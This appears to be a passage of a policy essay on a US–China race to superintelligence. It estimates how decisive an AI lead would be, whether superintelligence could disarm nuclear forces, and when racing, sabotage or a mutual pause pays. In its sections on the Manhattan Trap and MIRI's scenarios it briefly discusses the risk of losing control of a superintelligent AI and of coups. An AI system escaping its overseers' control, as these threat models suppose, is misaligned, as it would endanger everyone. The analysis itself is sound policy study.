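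Stolen weights would close the gap in a day, but under Cotra's model it could reopen. Suppose the US has 11 times as much compute as China, the estimate that assumes tighter restrictions. With a stolen AI researcher and one-eleventh of the computing power for experiments, China's research would run at 1/√11, or 30%, of the American speed. If AIs did nearly all the work and had to share the same scarce chips with the experiments, the figure would be 9%. Aschenbrenner is right that theft could let China start its own intelligence explosion from the same point, but China would progress much more slowly unless it kept stealing weights.

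*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts possible futures into eight worlds by three questions: whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off, whether copying is easy, and whether China is racing. A narrow lead could prove decisive in the four worlds with superintelligence, but in two of them copying is easy and a first mover's advantage may be short-lived. Only the other two combine superintelligence with a lead that is hard to close, and an advocate of racing has to assume both conditions. The eight worlds aren't equally likely, so this isn't a 25% forecast.

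### From research to usable power

The strongest case that AI will not quickly turn into power comes from researchers who expect AI to keep improving fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and take the prospect of self-improvement seriously. But they argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than how fast the technology improves. They see institutions as a source of stability during the transition, but also as needing serious reform. They want many kinds of defense, centered on resilience, with the alignment of AI models as only one part.

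Kapoor and colleagues disagree with two groups. One thinks superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a view they attribute to many AI executives and even to some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other treats today's professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit them. Against the first view, even if AI discovers drugs much faster, clinical trials still take years, so the discoveries reach patients slowly. But people can redesign trials, contrary to the second view, and Kapoor and colleagues want to study how.

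Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that the usual tests measure progress toward self-improvement. Most of these tests use tasks where success is easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This seriously qualifies METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks. The recent breakthroughs in mathematics don't remove this limitation, because people and computers can check a proof, but they do show that AI can go much further in checkable fields than most people expected. Mollick (2026) recalls in *The Organizational AI Gap* that betting markets were expecting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 only weeks before a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model found one.

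Mollick says that teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive, but their companies haven't, because nobody knows how to coordinate work, train everyone else, or manage when three people can do a department's job. When a company gives AI to 10,000 employees, each of them uses it separately through a private account. A defense ministry is larger than almost any company, and a new weapon requires cooperation from even more departments.

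A government that fears for its survival can waive many of the rules that slow medicine. It can't waive the time needed to build factories, test weapons and train soldiers. Suppose a new weapon normally takes four years to design and six to test, build and learn to use. If superintelligence makes design ten times as fast and everything else twice as fast, the whole process takes

4/10 + 6/2 = 3.4 years.

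That is about three times as fast as before, but Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War assumes a tenfold speedup. A rival two years behind would already have had its own superintelligence for more than a year when the first of these weapons was ready. To field the weapons and use them before the rival catches up, the leader would need a longer lead or much faster factories.

The robot factories that Aschenbrenner expects would eventually remove much of the delay, but people have to build the first ones with ordinary machines and supply chains, and China has more experience than anyone with mass production. Hacking is quicker because software needs no factory. American models are already much better at hacking than Chinese ones, and a surprise attack could do great damage. But to dominate a country by hacking, the attacker would have to keep its military disabled while the defenders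 replaced equipment and repaired their software, probably with AI of their own.

The war in Ukraine shows that armies can overcome organizational delays and change quickly when they must, but this applies to both sides. Ukraine went from buying hobby drones in 2022 to making over a million drones a year by 2024. Russia copied Ukraine's methods and expanded its own production, and neither side gained a decisive advantage.

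Economic dominance would take longer still. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, divides the competition into five races: developing AGI, adopting AI in the economy, using it in the military, selling it abroad and avoiding disaster. He argues that the first country to reach advanced AI gains benefits over time rather than all at once, and that accidents and misuse will reduce them. Suppose the first country gains 10 units of benefit a year from AI but loses 4 to accidents, while a second starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 2. The second country's total catches up eight years after the first country starts. This assumes the first country can't use its two-year head start to stop the second.

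### Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in AI could become dominance. He writes that it "seems likely" that superintelligence would give its owner the means to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. "Likely" means 55 to 80% on the intelligence agencies' scale. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. All of this would have to work at about the same time.

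Submarines are probably the hardest part. Seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so searchers depend largely on sound, but layers of water at different temperatures bend it and background noise hides it. AI can pick out fainter signals, but searchers still need enough sensors in the right waters, where the other side can find and remove them. China's submarine force is more vulnerable than Russia's. It has only about six ballistic missile submarines, half as many as Russia has, and they are noisier than American ones, though they can stay near home, protected by Chinese ships and aircraft.

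Launchers on trucks are easier to see, but they move. An intercontinental missile takes half an hour to arrive, and in that time a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour can reach any point within 20 kilometers, an area of over 1,200 square kilometers. The attacker would need to track it continuously despite clouds, tunnels and decoys. AI should help a great deal with this, because satellites already collect more images than people can examine. Drones waiting close to the launchers could shorten the half hour to minutes, if they could get there unnoticed.

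Even very good weapons may not be good enough. If the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each of a dozen submarines at sea, its chance of sinking all of them is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

A single survivor could still carry dozens of warheads, which missile defense would then have to stop. Aschenbrenner's example is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders intercepted 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. Against 300 nuclear warheads, the same rate would let three through, enough to destroy three cities. Intercontinental missiles would also be harder to stop than Iran's weapons, many of which were slow drones. They release their warheads in space, sometimes with decoys, and the warheads come down at several kilometers a second.

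The two layers of offense and defense can be combined. If a rival has N warheads, the attacker destroys a share x before launch, and defenses stop a share m of the rest, the expected number that get through is

N × (1 − x) × (1 − m).

China has roughly 600 warheads. If the US destroyed 95% of them and intercepted 90% of the rest, three would get through. To have a 95% chance that none did, it would have to destroy 99% on the ground and intercept more than 99% of the rest. This calculation assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. But a method that found one submarine might find them all, which would make complete success more likely than calculated. A single mistaken assumption could also make the whole attack fail.

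The rival would also have time to respond. It could build more warheads, add decoys, or prepare to launch as soon as it detected an attack. Launching on warning is dangerous, but it is a cheap defense against an attack on missiles on the ground. Russia has worked for years on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defenses. A country with somewhat worse AI could use it to hide its weapons, and hiding a missile truck should usually be easier than finding every one. The United States couldn't rehearse the whole attack, so its president would have to risk millions of American lives on an untested plan.

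These are the limits of known weapons, and Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that a superintelligence might find a new method, such as a way to disable nuclear command systems remotely. Nobody can rule that out, but it has no known mechanism, so "likely" is too strong. A 40% chance with a two-year lead, and somewhat less with a shorter one, is already a generous estimate.

A leader that failed to disarm its rival could still achieve subnuclear dominance, meaning it might win any conventional war and dominate most of the world's trade. That would be frightening for the weaker country and very valuable for the stronger one, but the lead would not be decisive.

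### The danger of believing in a first-mover advantage

Governments act on their estimate of d, whether or not it is accurate. In the earlier example, a trailing country did better by sabotaging the leader if it thought the lead had more than about a two-thirds chance of being decisive. If the true chance were 20% but the trailing country's government believed it was 70%, it would start a conflict to prevent dominance that probably wouldn't have happened.

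RAND saw a mild form of this in exercises where participants advised the US government during an AGI crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. RAND also used game theory to model the trade-off between the perceived advantage of being first and dangers such as losing control of AI or going to war. The results suggest that incentives will continue to favor acceleration.

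Frelinger and Mueller argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race, which seriously endangers the US. They propose their "AGI Rideout" strategy to solve this problem. They model it on the Cold War, when strategic developments, most famously the missile submarine, made the nuclear rivalry more stable. Once each superpower could absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, neither had much to gain by striking first.

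For AI, Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the industry hard to disable and preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. The US could then withstand a rival's breakthrough or an attack on its own data centers. They don't propose slowing AI down, and they want to leave future leaders as many options as possible.

This strategy would raise the American k and lower China's d in the chain from a lead to dominance. If China did the same, the American d would fall too, and both governments would have less reason to hurry or to attack. The strategy is a sensible precaution for anyone unsure about d, because it helps whether AI arrives suddenly or gradually. It also makes the US less dependent on the honesty of Chinese promises or the accuracy of American intelligence.

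Resilience works best when it is least needed. If a superintelligence really could find every submarine and shut down every army, backup data centers and better air defenses wouldn't save the country that came second. The strategy also leaves companies free to race, so it does little to prevent one of them from losing control of its AI. Mazarr adds mutual restraint and reassurance to resilience, which would address the rival's fears more directly but requires the rival's cooperation.

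### How likely a lead is to be decisive

The evidence supports a rough value of d for leads of different lengths. The table splits d into the chance that AI ability diverges very widely before the rival catches up, the chance that the leader converts the gap into overwhelming conventional and economic power in time, and the chance that this power then defeats nuclear deterrence. All the values are judgments based on the evidence above, with plausible ranges in parentheses.

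| Lead | Very wide gap in ability | Converted into power in time | Nuclear deterrent fails | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) | 0.25 (0.1–0.5) | 0.3 (0.1–0.5) | 4% (under 1% to 18%) |
| 12 months | 0.65 (0.45–0.8) | 0.4 (0.2–0.65) | 0.35 (0.15–0.6) | 9% (1–31%) |
| 24 months | 0.8 (0.6–0.9) | 0.6 (0.35–0.8) | 0.4 (0.2–0.65) | 19% (4–47%) |

The comparable figures inferred from Aschenbrenner's wording were 35% for a lead of months and 85% for a two-year lead, and Hendrycks and Khoja's wording suggested about 70%. If a two-year lead has a 19% chance of becoming dominance, rather than 85%, the chance that Aschenbrenner's early government project produces dominance falls from 51% to about 11%. Subnuclear dominance is much more likely because it doesn't require the last step. Its chance for a surviving two-year lead is 0.8 × 0.6, or about 48%, which is high enough for China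 to worry about such a lead.

The first column is the easiest to check. The chance of a very wide gap would rise if METR repeated its assessment in 2027 and found progress at four or five times the old pace, or if expert reviewers began accepting papers that agents had written from start to finish. It would fall if the speedup stayed near twofold while researchers used far more AI. Whether the gap with China is growing or shrinking matters as much, and should be measured by ability on a fixed set of private tests.

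The most useful evidence on whether a lead would convert into power would be the time it takes to go from an AI-produced design to a weapon fielded in large numbers. A few cases of under a year would justify a much higher d, as would robot factories that expand with little human labor. If companies still can't spread the productivity of Mollick's small teams after several more generations of models, d should be lower for every length of lead.

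Evidence about nuclear weapons will be the hardest to get, because a country that learned to track submarines would keep that secret. Outsiders may have to rely on watching what nuclear powers do. If China moved more missiles onto trucks or kept more of them ready to launch on warning, that would show its leaders feared a disarming strike, though they could be wrong. An American test in which defenses stopped many long-range missiles at once, despite realistic decoys, would be better evidence. It would also probably prompt Russia and China to build more missiles.

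## How good the odds must be for each policy to pay

Whether a policy is worth adopting depends on its chance of bringing American dominance, how much it adds to the risk of catastrophe, and how bad a world without that dominance would be. A policy can therefore be worth adopting even if its chance of bringing dominance is small, or reckless even if that chance is good. Someone who thinks a world without American dominance would be tolerable should accept very little extra risk to avoid it.

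### The four documents side by side

All the percentages below are inferences from the authors' wording. The ranges in parentheses shift every guess behind a figure in the same direction.

| Document | Recommended policy | Chance of US dominance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | An early government project | 51% (35–73%) | 4% (under 1% to 15%) |
| US–China Commission's report | A federally funded race to AGI | 3–42% | |
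| Amodei's and Anthropic's papers | Tighter chip controls, less distillation, secure labs | 15% (5–33%) | 1% (under 1% to 5%) |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Deterrence of every bid for dominance | | 14% (3–39%) if the US makes a bid |

The Commission never described what would happen if Congress refused to fund its program, so its last cell is empty. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want any state to bid for dominance, and they don't estimate how often a state would try anyway. Their 14% is the chance that an American bid would survive the sabotage they expect and then prove decisive.

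Going by Aschenbrenner's wording, an early project adds 47 percentage points to the odds of a decisive US lead. Amodei's policies add about 14. Both gains shrink if a lead is less decisive than Aschenbrenner and Amodei think. If a two-year lead has the 19% chance of being decisive estimated earlier, Aschenbrenner's project reaches only 11%. If a lead of 12 to 24 months has a 14% chance of being decisive and a shorter one has 4%, Amodei's policies reach 4 or 5%.

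### How much risk a race can justify

Suppose a decisive US lead is worth 1 to the American government, a world without one is worth m, and a catastrophe such as extinction is worth 0. Let c be the chance of catastrophe, and p the chance of a decisive US lead if there is no catastrophe. The expected value is then

(1 − c) × (m + p × (1 − m)).

Suppose racing raises p from 0.4 to 0.6, and c would be 5% without it. If m is 0.5, not racing is worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 and racing is worth 0.8 × (1 − c), so racing is the better choice as long as its total catastrophe risk stays below 16.9%. If m is 0.9, the limit falls to 7.0%, so racing can add only two percentage points to the original 5% risk.

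The next table shows the same test for the two sets of proposals that allow a comparison, again assuming a 5% risk of catastrophe if the US doesn't adopt them.

| Source of the odds | Change in p | Highest acceptable c if m = 0.5 | Highest acceptable c if m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 40% to 60% | 16.9% | 7.0% |
| Aschenbrenner's wording | 4% to 51% | 34.6% | 9.7% |
| Aschenbrenner, with a less decisive lead | 0.5% to 11% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
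| Amodei's wording | 1.4% to 15.3% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Amodei, with a less decisive lead | 0.6% to 4.5% | 8.6% | 5.4% |

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They base this on surveys in which 38 to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. At 15%, Aschenbrenner's project is easily worthwhile by his own odds if m is 0.5, but narrowly fails if a lead is less decisive. If m is 0.9, even a race that was certain to produce a decisive lead would fail, because the limit on acceptable risk would be 14.5%.

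*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Hendrycks and colleagues, who fear that officials would "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Officials who put m at 0.5 would not be making an arithmetic mistake by tolerating that risk. To change their minds, a critic would have to persuade them that m or the risk is higher than they think.

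The value of m depends largely on how often China dominates when the US doesn't. Suppose Chinese dominance is worth 0.1 to Washington and a world that nobody dominates is worth 0.9. Then m is 0.5 only if China would dominate in half of the cases where the US doesn't. That is hard to believe, because China is several months behind and even a two-year lead would probably not be decisive. If China would dominate in 5% of those cases, m is 0.86.

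Aschenbrenner and Amodei would object that an m of 0.9 is too high for a shared world. Amodei expects China to turn equal AI into a commanding lead, and Aschenbrenner fears a close race in which nobody can risk being careful. Both are serious reasons to lower m. But a failed American race could also lower m, by leaving the two countries more hostile. If it cut m from 0.9 to 0.8, the limit in the first example would fall from 7.0% to 2.9%, which is below the risk of not racing.

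Running the model in reverse gives the break-even odds for the Commission's program. Suppose the program raised the catastrophe risk from 5% to 10%, and the chance of dominance without it was 5%. With m at 0.5, the program would have to raise the chance of dominance to about 11% to break even, well within the Commission's implied range. With m at 0.9, it would have to raise that chance to 55%, above the top of the range.

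Chip controls are the easiest of these policies to justify. A law that slows China down doesn't require American companies to speed up, so it may add nothing to the risk of losing control. In that case, any gain in p would be enough to justify it, unless it also raised the risk of war, which it could do, especially over Taiwan.

Deterrence gives up the chance of dominance (p) to reduce the risk of catastrophe (c). Suppose an American bid has a 14% chance of bringing dominance and a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that successful deterrence leaves nobody dominant. With m at 0.9, deterrence is better if its own risk of catastrophe is below about 14%. With m at 0.5, that risk must be below about 3%, which would be hard to achieve while nuclear powers threaten each other's data centers.

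### The rival's choice

So far p has been fixed, but a rival can change it. By the test used earlier for Aschenbrenner's plan, sabotage pays when

s × g × L > C.

Here g is the chance that a bid for dominance succeeds if no one interferes, and C is the loss from attacking, including from retaliation. If an attack has an even chance of working (s = 0.5) and C is one-fifth of the loss from being dominated (L), sabotage is worthwhile when g is above 0.4.

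This makes a somewhat stronger bid worse than a weaker one. With g at 0.39, the rival does nothing and the leader has a 39% chance of dominance. With g at 0.41, the rival attacks, and the leader's chance falls to about 20%. The leader gets back to 40% only when g reaches 0.8. In between, a leader that spends money to widen its lead is worse off than if it had stayed just below the threshold, and the attack might also start a war.

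In the first example, with m at 0.5, an attack that cut p from 0.6 to 0.3 would make racing worse than not racing, even if racing carried no risk of catastrophe. Racing would be worth 0.65, compared with 0.665 for not racing.

China acts on its own estimate of g. If American essays and speeches persuaded China that g for a two-year lead was 0.85 when it was 0.19, China would attack, and the US would have about a 10% chance of dominance instead of 19%.

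China might hold back for other reasons. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity". In the model, this means C is large. If retaliation would be at least half as bad as domination, an attack with an even chance of working is never worthwhile. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

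### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) made much the same point about sabotage in *The Manhattan Trap*, a few months before the MAIM proposal, as part of a broader argument that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They grant the racers' premises that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They then examine what else must be true if those premises hold.

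A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, since rivals could match slow progress or interfere with it. It also requires a way around nuclear deterrence. A rival that believes an American project could achieve both will see the project as a threat to its existence. The rival can keep up by stealing the research if its spies can get into the project, but otherwise it has a reason to attack.

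Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the US would have no race to win. The US might try to hide the project, but the data centers are too large to hide. Or the rival might not attack because it thinks it could win the race itself, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

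The strongest historical evidence against this step is that the US did not attack the Soviet nuclear program in the 1940s, despite its monopoly on the bomb and von Neumann's advice to strike. A government can have a strong reason for preventive war and still decide against it, so the premises imply a danger of war but not a high probability of one. A less dramatic possibility is that a rival steals the model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the rival could then always catch up, provided it was good enough at using and improving the model. A shortage of chips would make that harder for China than they suggest.

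If the project survives its rivals, its builders could still lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general. They argue that the racers' premise makes it worse and more likely, because an AI that could defeat every army would be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and a sudden jump in ability would leave the least time to develop new safeguards. In the model above, anyone who claims a high d should therefore also accept a higher c.

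Aschenbrenner would reply that a long lead gives the US time to work on safety. That works only if the lead lasts and the government is willing to use the time for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the government would be willing, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. The voluntary commitments the administration signed with AI companies in September are a small reason to be less pessimistic.

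The last danger is a coup, which could happen even if the US wins and keeps control of the AI. The few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over other Americans that the US had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. A project built quickly and in secret would also have little public oversight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that American dominance turns into a dictatorship worth 0.1. A decisive US lead is then worth 0.91 on average instead of 1, only 0.01 more than a world without a decisive lead is worth to someone who values that world at 0.9.

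An advocate can answer that the right comparison is with a Chinese dictatorship. This is a good reply if China would otherwise dominate, but not if the likely alternative is a world with several powers.

The more likely someone thinks a decisive lead is, the more the argument applies. Someone who puts d at 0.85 must accept serious dangers of war and loss of control, while at 0.19 they can expect a calmer rival but have much less to gain. The argument doesn't apply to trying to stay ahead in technology generally, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from a race to superintelligence.

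### Whether a promise to hold back would last

Katzke and Futerman think the US and China are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Racing might be inevitable if they were in a prisoner's dilemma instead, where each would prefer to race whatever the other did.

In one example, the US is 90% sure it could control a superintelligence. If the US doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, and the US considers that outcome as bad as losing control of its own. The US therefore builds, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision, even if it couldn't rule that out.

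How much trust is enough depends on the payoffs. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one country races, the argument requires that it get 2 and the other get 0. (The published table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the country that holds back, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.) If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10q for restraint and 1 + q for racing, so restraint is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%.

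That supports their view that inspections could be far from perfect. But the 0 for being left behind is very mild for governments that supposedly put survival first. If it were −10, q would have to be above 58%, and inspections would need to be much better.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that either game is possible. In their model, two equal countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and acceleration by either one imposes an expected harm on both. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, both countries race whatever the other does, unless the harm is larger than one-fifth of the difference in value between first and second place. With first place worth 1, restraint is stable if the harm is above 0.1 when second place is worth 0.5, or above 0.02 when second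 place is worth 0.9.

The longer version of the game has many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. If AGI seems far off, the profits from ordinary AI matter more, and restraint is easier to sustain if careful development earns more than fast development. Investors now mostly reward speed, so careful development probably doesn't earn more.

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher gives a general form of the test applied earlier to Tegmark's suicide race, in reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. If doom is D times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is stable once the chance of doom is above

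1 / (1 + D).

The threshold is 10% if D is 9, and 1% if D is 99. It doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but how sure each side must be that the other will keep its word does, which is why that second threshold could rise from 11% to 58%.

Real rivals aren't equal, and this creates a problem for the argument that a large American lead would make a pause easier. Roussel and colleagues let one country be ahead, and assume that a country can race or pause. Let r be the rival's chance of winning if both pause. With their 15% risk from racing, a winner who takes everything and modest uncertainty about the outcome, their formula says that a country honors a mutual pause if catastrophe is at least

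5.18 × r − 1

times as bad as winning is good. For two equal countries, the figure is 1.6. If the US has an 80% chance of winning, it is only 0.04 for the US but 3.1 for China. A long lead makes the leader happy to pause and gives the trailing country more reason to cheat. Roussel and colleagues describe the pressure to race as greatest near parity, but by their own formula, parity is where a mutual pause is easiest to sustain.

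The numbers are based on the assumption that both governments see the danger the same way. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once a model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

Any pause would also need inspections that reveal cheating without giving away other secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research suggesting that arms control works best when a technology's military and civilian forms are easy to tell apart and the economy doesn't depend on the technology. They concede that AI in general doesn't meet these conditions, but think a superintelligence project would, because it would need enormous data centers and nobody would yet be using its product.

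That argument was more convincing in 2024. By late 2026, the companies closest to automating AI research were doing this work in commercial data centers, with models they also sold to customers. Inspectors could count the chips from power use and delivery records, but would have trouble telling a superintelligence project from work on the next commercial model. A treaty might therefore have to limit all very large training runs, which would cost both economies much more.

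### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares racing with three alternatives. It rates each scenario for four dangers, including "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Closest proposal | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
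|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Tegmark's | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | Aschenbrenner's and the Commission's | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | American policy in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | MAIM | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The matches in the second column are inferences, with two exceptions. Barnett and Scher liken Threat of Sabotage to MAIM, and they say they based the national project on ideas from Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Amodei's later proposals, which would have private companies operate under binding regulation, fall somewhere between the second and third rows.

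An Off Switch is the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could build it without agreeing to use it. Barnett and Scher want governments to use it eventually, in a halt that might last decades, and admit that a government could abuse the same powers.

MIRI's ratings are judgments without probabilities, and they reflect its view that losing control is the default result of building superintelligence soon. A reader who puts that risk at 5% would rank the scenarios differently. But even MIRI rates a national project no worse than the light-touch approach for loss of control, and better for misuse. A national project looks best compared with private companies racing without much supervision, and worst compared with a halt. Advocates and critics of racing often disagree because they compare it with different alternatives.

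Barnett and Scher also note that deterrence would require labs to have security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage them. It isn't obvious that any set of defenses would do both, especially as AI makes smaller groups better at hacking.

A national project would be safer if it could stop training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes checkpoints where staff must show that the next stage is safe, and a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to block training. The project would keep measuring how hard alignment is and abandon the race if safety looked unachievable.

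The model shows how valuable that option could be. Return to the race that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 with m at 0.5, and suppose its catastrophe risk is equally likely to be 2% or 40%. The average is 21%, above the 16.9% limit, so a government that had to commit in advance shouldn't race. If it could discover the true risk in time and stop when it was 40%, the project would be worth

0.5 × 0.784 + 0.5 × 0.665 ≈ 0.72,

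compared with 0.665 for never starting. This assumes that tests reveal the danger before it is too late, and that stopping puts the US back where it began. If the project had frightened China into a race of its own, stopping would leave the US worse off than before.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at three summits in 2026. The first, in Beijing in May, ended without a signed agreement on guardrails, according to Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September, officials held a first AI dialogue while President Trump publicly rejected guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

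During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments formally agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with another meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". The dialogue's stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

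On November 19 the leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence but hadn't discussed what it meant. The US had tightened its limits on advanced chip exports just before the meeting.

The incident channel could be useful if an American training run failed mysteriously, because officials could ask Beijing about it before deciding that China had attacked. But neither country has agreed to limit its AI development or admit inspectors, and the published wording does not indicate whether the chance that China would honor a pause is closer to 11% or 58%.

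Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972. At that pace, a US–China treaty on superintelligence would come in 2035, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030. Cooperation is possible in that both governments will discuss the subject, but a verified pause before 2030 would require them to move much faster than Washington and Moscow did, probably after a serious accident.

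### Whether forecasting a race helps to cause one

In a trust dilemma, a forecast can be self-fulfilling. Suppose each government will hold back only if it is at least 58% sure that the other will, and each is now 65% sure. If influential forecasts of a race lower each government's confidence to 50%, both will race.

Rendall and colleagues think this is a real danger. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds the story of a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that US decisions to relax chip controls don't look like a consistent effort to race either. But they say China may feel forced to race if the story becomes widely believed.

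American talk of a race can't fully explain the competition between the US and China. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, and companies in both countries would compete for customers even if no official had ever mentioned a race. But Alibaba's plan doesn't show whether the Chinese government wants a decisive military lead, which is what an American government would most need to know.

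Forecasts can also encourage restraint if they make the danger more vivid. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, a fear that would make a pause easier to sustain. Some of their evidence is out of date, such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has better evidence. It mentions that Xi Jinping recently spoke of the risk of losing control, and that 63% of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly.

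In his essay, Aschenbrenner warns both that superintelligence could escape control and that whoever comes second could be permanently left behind. The first warning makes restraint more attractive to both governments, but the second makes each afraid to hold back alone. Trump has repeated a version of the second, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Beijing believes that, its estimate of g rises and sabotage looks more worthwhile.
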